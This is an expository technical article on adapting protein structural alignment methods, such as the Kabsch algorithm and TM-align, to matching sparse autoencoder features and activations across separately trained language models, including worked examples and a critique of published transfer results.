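# Matching neural network features across models with methods from protein structural alignment

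## Two structures and no list of matching parts

Feature matching across neural networks means deciding which properties represented inside one trained network correspond to which properties represented inside another. It is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Structural biologists have worked on a similar task for decades. They match the parts of two proteins using the proteins' three-dimensional shapes, often with no list of matching parts to start from, and they now routinely use programs to find such a list. The two problems reduce to nearly the same mathematics, so the protein methods might also be able to match the features of networks.

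### Residues and their positions

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, folded into a compact shape. Programs that compare folds usually keep only one atom per residue, the alpha-carbon, which sits on the chain's backbone where the side group branches off. Sahakyan, Mutz and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the protein universe with distant similarity detection methods* that the alpha-carbons are enough to represent the fold and that using only them speeds up the calculation. A protein of 150 residues becomes a list of 150 points in space, in chain order.

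The coordinates of those points depend on the molecule's position and orientation when its shape was measured or predicted. To compare two proteins point by point, a biologist first overlays them by turning and shifting one until it lies as closely as possible on the other. (Biologists call this overlay "superposition", a word that interpretability researchers use for something unrelated.) The usual measure of fit is the root-mean-square deviation, or RMSD, which is the square root of the average squared distance between each residue and its partner.

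Computing RMSD requires a correspondence, meaning a list of which residue in one structure matches which in the other. Two snapshots of one protein have the same residues in the same order, so the pairs are already known. Two closely related proteins have similar sequences, so aligning the sequences gives the pairs. In both cases, a standard algorithm then computes the best rotation directly. But evolution changes sequences much faster than folds. According to Sahakyan and colleagues, structure comparison becomes the better tool below roughly 20% sequence identity. In that range, two proteins may have similar shapes but no known correspondence. Structural alignment means finding one from the shapes. Two widely used programs do this differently. Dali compares the distances inside each protein, and TM-align repeatedly refits an overlay.

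### Features, latents and dictionaries

A language model turns each piece of text into a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers, its activation, which every layer revises. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in these vectors, such as "this text is in French". Individual neurons often don't correspond to single features. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Their suggested explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction in the space. This can work because only a few features are present in any one input.

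If that is right, one can try to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite an activation x as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set:

x ≈ b + h₁(x)d₁ + h₂(x)d₂ + … + hₘ(x)dₘ

Here b is a constant offset, dⱼ is a fixed vector of length one called the decoder direction, and hⱼ(x) is how strongly unit j activates on input x. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so most terms are zero most of the time. A unit, together with its activation and decoder direction, is called a latent, and the full set of latents is called a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and did most of their analysis on one with 4,096.

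A latent is only a candidate for a feature. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two and shows that even latents can be "the same" in several senses. Two latents may point in the same direction, they may be active on the same inputs, or removing either one may change the model's output in the same way. Direction and activity are independent. The paper constructs SAEs with perfect reconstruction in which two latents share a direction but are never active together, and others in which two latents are always active together but have perpendicular directions. When the output depends linearly on the activation, the similarity of two latents' effects equals the similarity of their activity multiplied by a cosine, so it cannot exceed the similarity of their activity.

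The closest thing a dictionary has to a shape is the arrangement of its decoder directions. Even if two dictionaries' arrangements matched perfectly, the matched latents might not respond to the same inputs, which limits any method borrowed from structural biology.

### No shared order and no shared axes

Suppose someone trains the same architecture twice from different random starting weights, then trains an SAE on each model. The models may behave almost identically, but latent 17 in one SAE has no particular relation to latent 17 in the other. The numbering is arbitrary because swapping two latents along with their weights doesn't change what the SAE computes, so nothing in training favours one order over another.

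The coordinate system is arbitrary too. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. Rotating that vector doesn't change the outputs if every weight matrix that reads or writes it is adjusted to compensate. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) lists this rotation among the symmetries of a small transformer, with the normalisation scales folded into the neighbouring matrices, and finds that independently trained copies differ by what looks like a random rotation. Inside the feed-forward layers, however, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so only reordering and rescaling the neurons leave the network unchanged.

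Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, call the two obstacles the permutation issue and the rotational issue. Two dictionaries trained at the same place in one network face only the permutation issue, since their decoder directions live in one space and the angle between two directions measures their similarity. Directions from different networks can't be compared this way until the rotation between their spaces is known. The spaces can also differ in size. Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m, two small open models in that study, have 512 and 768 dimensions, so a more general linear map has to replace the rotation.

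### Two unknowns, each easy given the other

Write x₁, …, xₙ for the decoder directions of one dictionary and y₁, …, yₙ for those of the other, and suppose for the moment that every latent has exactly one partner. The unknowns are the pairing π and the rotation R, and the aim is to make the total mismatch small:

Σᵢ ‖R xᵢ − y_π(i)‖²

Moving the centre of each protein to the origin removes the shift between them, and the expression for alpha-carbons is then the same.

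If π is known, a closed formula gives the best R. Statisticians call this method orthogonal Procrustes, and structural biologists call it the Kabsch algorithm. If R is known, one finds the best π by rotating the first set, filling an n-by-n table with the squared distance from every Rxᵢ to every yⱼ, and picking exactly one entry from each row and column so that the total is smallest. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly.

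The problem is harder when neither is known, because both must be found together. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026), which aligns image models with text models, points out that this joint problem is non-convex, so a search that only takes improving steps can stop at a poor answer. In that paper's setting, random starting points gave little signal to build on. Trying every pairing is infeasible because the number of ways to pair two sets of 4,096 latents has about 13,000 digits.

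Lan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a right triangle. For example, suppose its corners in one network are a = (0, 0), b = (3, 0) and c = (0, 4). In a second network, the same triangle is rotated by a quarter turn and its corners are listed in a different order, as p = (−4, 0), q = (0, 0) and r = (0, 3). If we know that a matches q, b matches r and c matches p, we can work out the rotation, and we can also work out the matches from the rotation. If we know neither, we can still compare side lengths. Corner a is 3 from one of the other corners and 4 from the other, and q is the only corner of the second triangle with those distances.

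Distances within a structure do not change when it rotates, so working from a table of them, called a distance matrix, removes R from the problem. Matching is still hard because whether a should match q now depends on what b and c match. Finding the best one-to-one matching when the score depends on pairs of matches is the quadratic assignment problem, which no known method solves quickly in general. Gromov-Wasserstein matching is a soft version that can spread a latent's weight over several partners while making the internal distances agree as well as possible.

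### What the matcher has to work with

Researchers speak of "aligning two models" in situations that differ a good deal in the information available.

The easiest case has paired inputs, where the same texts or images go through both models. The inputs then serve as known pairs for fitting the rotation, a task that *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) describes as plain regression. Paired inputs can also be used to match latents directly. Lan and colleagues match each latent in one model to the latent in the other whose activation correlates with it most strongly over the same tokens (the pieces into which a model splits text), so they compare only models that split text identically. They then compare the arrangement of the decoder directions. This second comparison uses weights, but the pairs came from shared text, so the result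 is not a match from weights alone.

In a second setting, one has activations from each model but no record of which belongs with which. Syrota and colleagues say that a single activation vector then carries no meaning by itself. A method can use only the distances between points and their distribution. They treat two models of the same data as two coordinate systems on one surface, so aligning the models means changing coordinates. Activations can be unpaired in two ways. Both models may have processed the same inputs, with one list shuffled, in which case an exact one-to-one match exists. Or the inputs may be different, as when Schnaus and colleagues take images from one dataset and captions from another. Under the assumptions of Syrota and colleagues, exact recovery is possible in the shuffled case, while with separate samples the estimate only approaches the right answer as the samples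 grow. Both papers match inputs rather than latents, but a rotation found this way helps with latents indirectly, by turning their matching into a linear assignment problem.

The setting with the least data provides only weights, either the decoder directions of two dictionaries or the weights of the networks themselves. McCann tried to match network weights in transformers with 104,448 parameters, trained on sequences of brackets, by searching for a reordering and rotation of one network that would make its weights agree with another's. The mean squared error of the worst-fitting weight matrix stayed between 0.264 and 0.298, far above the threshold of 0.001 set beforehand. This was despite the networks sharing their input and output weights, which should have made matching easier. A rotation fitted on paired activations did align the same networks, so the search seems to have failed because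 it relied on weights, which can differ between networks whose activations are the same up to a rotation.

Paired inputs are like a sequence alignment in biology because they supply the matching pairs from evidence other than shape. Blind matching is like structural alignment. It uses no paired inputs, labels or known correspondences, so it covers both of the harder settings. The closest parallel is matching two dictionaries using only their decoder directions. Unpaired activations provide somewhat more information than a set of alpha-carbon positions, since they also show how often each latent is active and which latents are active together.

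Most of the protein vocabulary has some counterpart for networks, though several of the counterparts are doubtful.

| Proteins | Networks | Does the parallel hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Residue | Latent | Doubtful: a residue is a physical part, while a latent depends on how somebody trained the SAE |
| Alpha-carbon position, 3 numbers | Decoder direction, hundreds or thousands of numbers | Yes, as a point to match |
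| Whole structure | Dictionary | Doubtful: a second SAE on the same network gives another dictionary |
| Order along the chain | None | No |
| Sequence alignment | Activations on paired inputs | Roughly: both supply pairs without using shape |
| Overlay | Rotation between activation spaces | Yes at equal width, doubtful otherwise |
| Distance matrix | Table of distances between decoder directions | Yes |
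| Correspondence between residues | Correspondence between latents | Doubtful where one latent does the work of several |

The lack of a chain order is a practical loss as well as a conceptual one. TM-align first guesses the pairs by writing each protein as a sequence of helices, strands and other local shapes and aligning the two sequences. This step doesn't work for dictionaries because their features have no order.

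### What a match is good for

Much of the demand for matching features comes from researchers who want to reuse work from one model in another. They usually describe latents and build probes (directions that score an activation for some concept) and steering vectors (directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations) for one model at a time. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that a direction from model A does not work unchanged in model B, because the two spaces have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. They fitted linear maps between three language models on neutral text and used them to transfer probes for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Steering vectors tended to lose more of their effect than probes,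 doing so in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria set in advance.

How well such a map works depends heavily on the text used to fit it. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) tested all 110 ordered pairs of 11 models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. A sentiment probe carried over by a map fitted on ordinary questions reached 81.7% accuracy, against 89.5% for the target's own probe. Adding 256 unlabelled reviews to the fitting data closed the gap, whereas fitting the map only on school mathematics problems left accuracy at 57.5%, not far above chance. They also carried over a direction that scores candidate answers for correctness. On the question set ARC-Challenge, it recovered only 16% of the gain from the target's own direction when the fitting data included 600 ARC questions without candidate answers.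 Adding candidate answers to those questions raised recovery to 88%. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) also reports uneven results for vectors that switch the language of a model's replies. When moved from a smaller Gemma model to a larger one, they worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

All of this relied on paired inputs, which are easy to get for two language models. Matching without them is useful when the inputs cannot be shared, because privacy rules restrict the data or because one model takes images and the other takes text.

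The other reason is scientific. Interpretability researchers want to know whether features are universal, that is, whether different networks learn the same ones. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are composed of features or whether features are a convenient description, but they read their own cross-model results as a sign that features exist beyond individual models. Lan and colleagues propose a weaker form of universality, in which the individual latents may differ but their arrangement is similar up to rotation, and they report high similarity between the middle layers of several models. They used shared text to pair the latents, so they didn't test whether the arrangement alone could identify the pairs. A blind match would be a stricter test. If it found the same pairs, it would also give researchers a starting point for comparing circuits, which are sets of causally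 connected features that together carry out a computation.

### Has anyone run a protein aligner on a network?

No published work seems to have run Dali, TM-align or a similar program on the features of a neural network, so the direct transfer is an untested proposal. The existing evidence comes from methods that use the same mathematics. Schnaus and colleagues trace their method to machine translation, where researchers aligned the word vectors of two languages without a bilingual dictionary. Much of that evidence concerns matching words, texts or images, so it bears only indirectly on matching latents.

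## Overlaying two models when the pairs are known

When the pairs are known, the Kabsch algorithm (orthogonal Procrustes) gives the best rotation, and its formula has a short derivation. Each point xᵢ in the first structure has a partner yᵢ in the second. These points are residues in proteins, while in networks they are usually the two models' activations on the same token, so a page of text provides hundreds of pairs.

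### Deriving the rotation

*A Purely Algebraic Justification of the Kabsch-Umeyama Algorithm* (Lawrence, Bernal and Witzgall, 2019) proves that the algorithm works in any number of dimensions, so it can be used on neural networks.

The first step is to subtract each set's average position (its centroid) from all its points. This loses nothing. If a rigid motion sends the first centroid anywhere other than onto the second, shifting it to close that gap lowers the total squared error by n times the gap squared. After centring, only the rotation R is left to find. Expanding the squares gives

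Σ‖Rxᵢ − yᵢ‖² = Σ‖xᵢ‖² + Σ‖yᵢ‖² − 2 Σ yᵢ·(Rxᵢ)

Rotation doesn't change lengths, so only the last sum depends on R, and the best R makes that sum as large as possible. It equals the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of RM, where

M = x₁y₁ᵀ + x₂y₂ᵀ + … + xₙyₙᵀ

is a d-by-d table recording how each coordinate of the first set varies with each coordinate of the second. Divided by n, it is the cross-covariance matrix.

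The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as M = VSWᵀ. V and W are orthogonal, meaning that they preserve lengths and angles, and S is diagonal with non-negative entries σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_d. Substituting this in, the trace of RM becomes the trace of ZS, with Z = WᵀRV. Z is orthogonal too, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace can't exceed σ₁ + … + σ_d. It reaches that limit when Z is the identity matrix, which happens when

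R = WVᵀ

The calculation needs no search or starting guess, but it does need enough pairs. If the points don't vary along some directions, the corresponding singular values are zero and the data don't determine R in those directions. A model with 512 dimensions therefore needs at least several hundred distinct activations, which are easy to collect.

### A small example

In this notation, the root-mean-square deviation is

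RMSD = √( Σ‖Rxᵢ − yᵢ‖² / n )

For proteins it is a length, usually in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). As an example, two sets each have four points in a plane, the first centred on the origin and the second on (5, 3).

| Pair | First set | Second set | Second set, centred | First set, rotated | Remaining distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | (5, 5) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 0 |
| 2 | (−2, 0) | (5, 1) | (0, −2) | (0, −2) | 0 |
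| 3 | (0, 1) | (3, 3) | (−2, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (7, 3) | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

Here M has rows (0, 8) and (−4, 0), its singular values are 8 and 4, and WVᵀ is a 90° anticlockwise rotation. After the rotation, the squared distances between the four pairs add up to 2, so the RMSD is √(2/4), or about 0.71. We can also get this total from the singular values without rotating anything. The squared lengths of the vectors in the two sets sum to 10 and 16, so the total is 10 + 16 − 2(8 + 4) = 2.

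Because RMSD averages squared distances, one badly placed loop can dominate the score of two otherwise similar proteins. The TM-score, which a later section covers, reduces this problem.

### Mirror images

Swapping the partners of points 3 and 4 turns the second set into its mirror image. The formula R = WVᵀ still gives an RMSD of 0.71, but the matrix it returns has determinant −1, so it is a reflection, and no rotation of the first set could produce that overlay.

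This matters for proteins because nearly all the amino acids in natural proteins have the same handedness, and a protein's mirror image is a different molecule. The algorithm therefore checks the determinant. If it is negative, the algorithm reverses the sign of the direction with the smallest singular value, which gives the best true rotation and adds 4σ_d to the squared error. In the example, the squared error rises from 2 to 18 and the RMSD from 0.71 to 2.12. *Protein Surface Matching by Combining Local and Global Geometric Information* (Ellingson and Zhang, 2012) uses the same check in a program that compares the pockets where proteins bind other molecules. The program starts from groups of four atoms with similar internal distances. A mirror image has identical internal distances, so the program also discards any starting overlay whose determinant isn't 1.

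Reflections between networks appear to be allowed for the residual stream of a typical transformer. The only nonlinear step acting directly on that stream is normalisation, and the common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its overall size, which no rotation or reflection changes. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods for large models, states the resulting symmetry for every orthogonal matrix, reflections included. An older version, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so the symmetry no longer covers every orthogonal matrix. Reflections that leave that direction unchanged are still allowed, and moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices can restore the full symmetry.

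Individual neurons, by contrast, allow only reordering and positive rescaling. A single SAE latent can't be reflected either, because its activation can't be negative. But the whole residual stream can be, because the encoder and decoder of any SAE trained on it can be reflected to match.

When the pairs are known, allowing reflections usually makes little practical difference in high dimensions. Excluding them increases the squared error by four times the smallest singular value, which can be a large share of the fit in three dimensions but is usually negligible in 512.

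### Models of different widths

If the second model is wider than the first, R becomes a tall matrix whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. It maps the narrower space into the wider one without changing any length or angle, so the derivation above still holds. Going from wide to narrow is harder because R has to discard dimensions, so the length of Rxᵢ depends on R.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can widen a transformer with such a matrix without changing its function, so every narrow model has exact wide equivalents. A wide model trained separately is not necessarily close to one of them, and it would be surprising if it were, since it presumably uses the extra dimensions for something.

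The usual alternative is an affine map, y ≈ Px + b, where P can be any matrix of the right shape. Fitting one is ordinary regression. An affine map can stretch and shear the space as well as rotate it, so it fits the training data at least as well as a rotation would. It also has more adjustable parameters, with 393,984 for a map from 512 to 768 dimensions compared with 130,816 for a rotation in 512 dimensions. A good affine fit is therefore weaker evidence than a good rotation fit that two models arrange their features in the same shape, and it doesn't guarantee that distances inside one model match distances inside the other.

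### One rotation between training runs

McCann tested the equal-width case on the 64-dimensional bracket-matching transformer described earlier and on Pythia-70m, which has nine public versions trained from different random seeds. McCann trained an SAE on a model from one seed, ran the same text through a model from another seed, and used the SAE to reconstruct the second model's activations. The score is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the average activation scores 0.

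Without a rotation, the SAE mostly failed. Across seven sites in Pythia-70m, the average score ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative at every site from the third layer's output onwards. After a Procrustes fit on paired activations, the same SAE scored between 0.85 and 0.99. The small transformer gave a similar result even when its copies shared no weights. Its scores ranged from −1.53 to −0.58 before the rotation and from 0.965 to 0.987 afterwards.

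This is good evidence that one rotation aligns most of the activity in two training runs. It is weaker evidence about individual features, because in McCann's control on the small transformer, random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations scored between 0.94 and 0.98. McCann cites this to show how badly the unrotated transfer fails, but it also means that an SAE can score well on vectors that contain no features if their overall spread is right.

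A more demanding test is whether each latent activates on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia-70m, rotation raised the average correlation from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44. Depending on the site, 15% to 51% of latents then had a correlation above 0.5. The rotation helps a lot, but many latents still behave differently in the second model, so McCann's conclusion that porting a feature interpretation takes "a single matrix multiplication" seems too strong.

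McCann also argues that the rotations are uniform random draws from all possible rotations. Something like this is plausible, since random starting weights favour no particular direction. The paper offers three tests:

- The distance between R and the identity matrix averages 31.99, against an expected 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. This shows only that R's diagonal entries sum to roughly zero.
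- R's eigenvalues, which record the angles through which it turns, spread around the circle as they would for a random rotation. They carry no information about which directions R turns.
- R is no closer to a mere reordering of the coordinates than a random rotation would be.

The third test is needed because a matrix that moves every coordinate along by one place would pass the other two. Together, the tests show that R is far from the identity and from any reordering, but they don't exclude other kinds of structure. Where activations barely vary, the data barely constrain the fit, so that part of R might look random whatever the true relation between the models. In a forum post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann says the uniformity claim is one of two that most need scrutiny.

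The larger of the two models has 71 million parameters, and all comparisons are between models with the same architecture and training data. McCann leaves tests on models above 10 billion parameters open. According to the abstract, the rotation transfers steering vectors, but in the reported experiments the vectors were moved without being rotated, and the rotated version appears in the post as a prediction.

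### An oddity in the decoder directions

One result in the paper is hard to reconcile with the rest. McCann trained a separate SAE on each seed and compared the SAEs' decoder directions without rotating them. At the intermediate layers of Pythia-70m, at least 99% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93.

This shouldn't happen if the two spaces differ by a random rotation. Two unrelated directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The best match among 4,096 unrelated directions should reach about 0.16, and the best among 50,000 just under 0.2. McCann's explanation is that the decoders agree while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But an SAE rebuilds activations by adding up decoder directions, so if the activations have rotated, decoder directions learned from them should have rotated too.

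A likelier explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights. If a script resets the random seed before training each SAE, latent 17 begins with the same decoder direction in both, and any latent that moves little during training, or never activates and so doesn't move at all, will still match at the end. The paper specifies the SAEs' architecture and training penalty but not how their weights were initialised, so this is a guess. It also reports that the Pythia SAEs used 256 sequences of 256 tokens, or about 65,000 tokens, which is very little data for an SAE.

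Research on SAEs trained on a single model, where no rotation is involved, makes the guess more plausible. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) varied only the SAE's random seed. With 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. A blog post from EleutherAI, their research group, reports about 53% overlap in another case, and less overlap as dictionaries grow. Definitions of a shared latent differ, but it would still be strange if SAEs on two different models agreed far better than SAEs on the same one.

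Applying the fitted rotation to one set of decoder directions and matching again would help show where the agreement comes from. This test takes little compute, but the paper doesn't report it. If the SAEs learned their directions from the models, the cosines should stay high or rise. If the agreement is left over from a shared starting point, they should fall towards 0.16.

The main result doesn't depend on the answer, because it uses one SAE and two sets of activations and doesn't involve the second SAE's decoder. McCann claims that high decoder cosines between models are real but misleading. That claim is in doubt, because in this case the high cosines may be an artefact.

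### Affine maps between sizes

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) worked with pairs of models of different widths. For each pair, they trained two affine maps on ordinary web text, one from the smaller model to the larger and one in the other direction, and added a penalty for any failure of the maps to undo each other.

To test a map, they ran the first layers of the smaller model, converted the activation, and used the larger model's remaining layers to finish the prediction. They also transferred whole SAEs from the smaller model to the larger one. One map converts the larger model's activation into the smaller model's space, the smaller model's SAE reconstructs it, and the other map converts the reconstruction back. Since both maps are affine, the whole chain is itself an SAE on the larger model.

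| Smaller and larger model | Prediction loss of each alone | Loss when the smaller feeds the larger | Variance the SAE misses in its own model | Variance it misses after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m | 3.60, 3.14 | 3.99 | 17% | 52% |
| GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 3.07, 2.77 | 3.08 | 11% | 39% |
| Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B | 2.52, 2.36 | 3.28 | 21% | 42% |

In the GPT-2 pair, the combined model predicts about as well as the smaller model alone, but in the other two pairs it does worse than either model. The transferred SAEs leave roughly two to four times as much variance unexplained as they did in the smaller model, partly because their directions all lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the smaller model's space. They are still useful as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, continuing to train a transferred SAE reached about 90% explained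 variance with 30–50% less computation than training from scratch, assuming the smaller model's SAE already existed.

Probes did better. Averaged over eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70m's activations was about as accurate on Pythia-160m as one trained on that model. Probes built from a few SAE latents also transferred in most tasks, but the probes for programming code and language identification needed retraining.

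The uneven language steering mentioned in the previous section also comes from this study, which moved vectors from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to the 9-billion-parameter one. The transferred German vector produced German in 83% of replies, against 85% for the larger model's own vector. The figures were 31% and 79% for Swedish, and 4% and 87% for Greek. In a few languages, such as French (69% against 9%), the transferred vector did much better because the larger model's own vector hardly worked. Languages that are more common in web text tended to transfer better. This may be because a map fitted on mostly English text captures little about the directions that other languages use, but the paper shows only a correlation.

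Chen and colleagues also tested which latents transfer well between models. They had a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, and classed a latent as structural if it activated on every version. In GPT-2, structural latents transferred fairly consistently, while latents tied to content tended to transfer either well or badly. They suggest this may be because larger models use their extra dimensions to represent more specific meanings. If so, some of the larger model's features have no counterpart in the smaller one, so no map between the models could match them.

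### What the known pairs contribute

Both studies show that a usable overlay exists between some pairs of models, close in McCann's case and rougher in Chen's, but neither shows that it can be found without knowing which activations correspond. McCann's fit used a batch of tokens run through both models, and Chen and colleagues trained on 180,000 web documents. Shuffling one model's activations before the fit would make M average over wrong pairs, and the fitted rotation would be useless.

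The fitted rotations could still serve as a reference for testing blind matching methods. One could give a blind method two Pythia-70m seeds without the pairing, then check how well its rotation moves an SAE between them compared with the rotation fitted on paired text.

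## Searching for the pairs and the overlay together

When the pairs are unknown, a program can guess them, compute the overlay that best fits the guess, and use that overlay to make a better guess. TM-align and several other protein aligners repeat the last two steps until the pairs stop changing. Some methods for translating between the vector spaces of language models use nearly the same loop. In both fields, the hard part is getting a good enough first guess.

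### TM-align step by step

Zhang and Skolnick (2005), in *TM-align*, describe a program that needs only the two lists of alpha-carbon positions. It starts from three guesses at the pairs:

- **Secondary structure.** The program labels each residue as helix, strand or coil, using the distances among five neighbouring alpha-carbons. It then aligns the two strings of labels, scoring 1 for each pair with the same label and subtracting 1 for each gap it opens.
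- **Gapless threading.** The program slides the shorter chain along the longer one without gaps and keeps the position with the best TM-score, a measure of fit that a later section defines.
- **A blend.** The program aligns the chains again, giving equal weight to the secondary-structure scores and to the distances from the best threading.

Each guess then goes through the same loop:

1. Overlay the structures using the current pairs. TM-align uses the rotation that gives the best TM-score, which can differ from the Kabsch rotation.
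2. Score every residue i of one protein against every residue j of the other with S(i, j) = 1 / (1 + dᵢⱼ²/d₀²), where dᵢⱼ is their distance after the overlay. The constant d₀ depends on the length of the shorter protein and is about 4.6 ångströms for 150 residues. Two residues in the same place score 1, two residues d₀ apart score 0.5, and distant residues score almost nothing.
3. Find the pairing with the highest total score that keeps both chains in order, subtracting 0.6 for each gap opened. The method for this is dynamic programming.
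4. Return to step 1 with the new pairs, and stop when they no longer change.

The loop usually converges within two or three rounds, and the program returns the alignment with the highest TM-score. In 2005 this took about half a second per pair of proteins, which was about 20 times as fast as Dali. Over the 17,086 comparisons for which Dali reported an alignment, TM-align's average TM-score was 0.271 and Dali's was 0.223. This comparison favours TM-align because it searches for high TM-scores and Dali doesn't.

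### Where the loop can go wrong

The two steps can undo some of each other's progress if they optimise different measures. Martínez, Andreani and Martínez (2007), in *Convergent algorithms for protein structural alignment*, found this problem in an older program, STRUCTAL, which chooses pairs to maximise a score and then chooses the overlay to minimise RMSD. As a result, the program often ends up switching between two alignments. To fix this, they used an overlay step that raises the same score as the pairing step. TM-align's special rotation serves a similar purpose.

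This fault is easy to avoid for latents. If both steps reduce the total squared distance Σ‖Rxᵢ − y_π(i)‖², the loop must stop, because there are only finitely many pairings.

The loop can still stop at a poor answer. Suppose both structures consist of the points (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), so they already coincide, but the search begins with the first one turned by 90°. Its outer points now lie closest to the second structure's inner points, and the pairing with the lowest total squared error matches outer points with inner ones. Given those pairs, the Kabsch algorithm returns the same 90° rotation, because no other rotation fits them better. The loop stops with a total squared error of 4, although the correct rotation would give 0. It would have found that rotation if it had started within about 51° of it.

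The result also depends on the starting guess when aligning real proteins. *Fr-TM-align* (Pandit and Skolnick, 2008) kept TM-align's loop almost unchanged but gave it better starting guesses. The program cuts both chains into fragments of 8 or 12 residues, overlays every fragment of one protein on every fragment of the other, and joins the good matches into many starting alignments. On 200 proteins not used for tuning, the average TM-score rose from 0.256 to 0.280. Most of those comparisons were between proteins with different folds. When each protein was compared only with its closest match, the score rose less, from 0.408 to 0.426. In *BioShell-Threading*, a slower random search mostly agreed with TM-align on more than 1,000 pairs of related proteins but clearly beat it on a few. Using Fr-TM-align instead removed virtually all of those differences.

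In *On the Difference in Quality between Current Heuristic and Optimal Solutions*, Arriagada and Poleksic (2012) compared TM-align with a much slower program that looks for the overlay placing the most residue pairs within 3 ångströms of each other. TM-align missed about 7% of pairs on average, with 5% for close relatives and 12% for proteins that share only a fold. The slower program isn't exact either, so the true gap may be larger. Even so, TM-align's shortcuts seem to miss fairly few pairs when the proteins are similar.

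### What chain order contributes

Dynamic programming finds the best order-preserving pairing without trying them all. Let F(i, j) be the best score from matching only the first i residues of one protein with the first j of the other. Either residues i and j are partners or at least one of them has no partner, so

F(i, j) = max{ F(i−1, j−1) + S(i, j), F(i−1, j) − g, F(i, j−1) − g }

where g is the penalty for leaving a residue out. (TM-align charges only for opening a gap, which takes slightly more bookkeeping.) For two proteins of 150 residues, the table has 22,500 entries. This works because matched residues keep their sequence. Once i has j as its partner, the residues before i can pair only with residues before j, so the program can solve the earlier part of the problem separately.

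Latents have no sequence, so many more pairings are possible. Two sets of 150 items have more than 10²⁶² one-to-one pairings, compared with about 10⁸⁹ that preserve order. This adds little difficulty once the overlay is fixed. Finding the best pairing is then a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly in time proportional to the cube of the number of latents. For 4,096 latents that is around 70 billion simple operations, which an ordinary computer can manage.

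Optimal transport is a softer alternative. It gives each possible pair a weight pᵢⱼ, so that one latent can divide its weight among several partners, and makes the weighted total of squared distances as small as possible. The overlay step then uses

M = Σᵢⱼ pᵢⱼ xᵢyⱼᵀ

instead of a sum over definite pairs, and otherwise works as before.

The more serious loss is the first guess. Sliding one chain along another gives at most a few hundred positions to try, and each position proposes a partner for every residue in the shorter chain. Secondary structure loses most of its value too, since without the order, a helix label only narrows a residue's partners down to all the helical residues in the other protein. (A network's layers do have an order, which may help in matching circuits.)

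### Protein aligners that ignore order

Chain order can also be misleading. Peanut lectin and concanavalin A, two plant proteins, have very similar folds, but their chains start at different places, as if someone had joined the ends of one chain and cut it somewhere else. Biologists call this a circular permutation. An aligner that requires matches to follow chain order can match the part before the cut or the part after it, but not both.

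Bhattacharya, Bhattacharyya and Chandra (2007), in *Comparison of protein structures by growing neighborhood alignments*, matched 219 residues of this pair, while Dali and two other programs matched 116 or 117 with about the same RMSD. They also compared 48 proteins with that general fold and found circular permutations in 107 of the 1,128 pairs.

Their program compares small neighbourhoods of residues in one protein with neighbourhoods in the other, computes the overlay that each match implies, and extends it to the whole structure. As long as one neighbourhood has a true counterpart, one of at most about n² overlays should be nearly right. A neighbourhood of six residues is enough because three pairs of points fix an overlay in three dimensions. This way of finding a starting overlay doesn't work for latents, because fixing a rotation in 512 dimensions takes several hundred pairs.

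Other programs keep TM-align's general plan and change only the pairing step. *Efficient protein alignment algorithm for protein search* describes two versions of an aligner that differ only in their final stage. One uses dynamic programming, and the other uses order-free matching, which finds larger alignments but runs slightly slower. US-align, the successor to TM-align, offers both order-preserving and order-free alignment, according to *US align protocols*.

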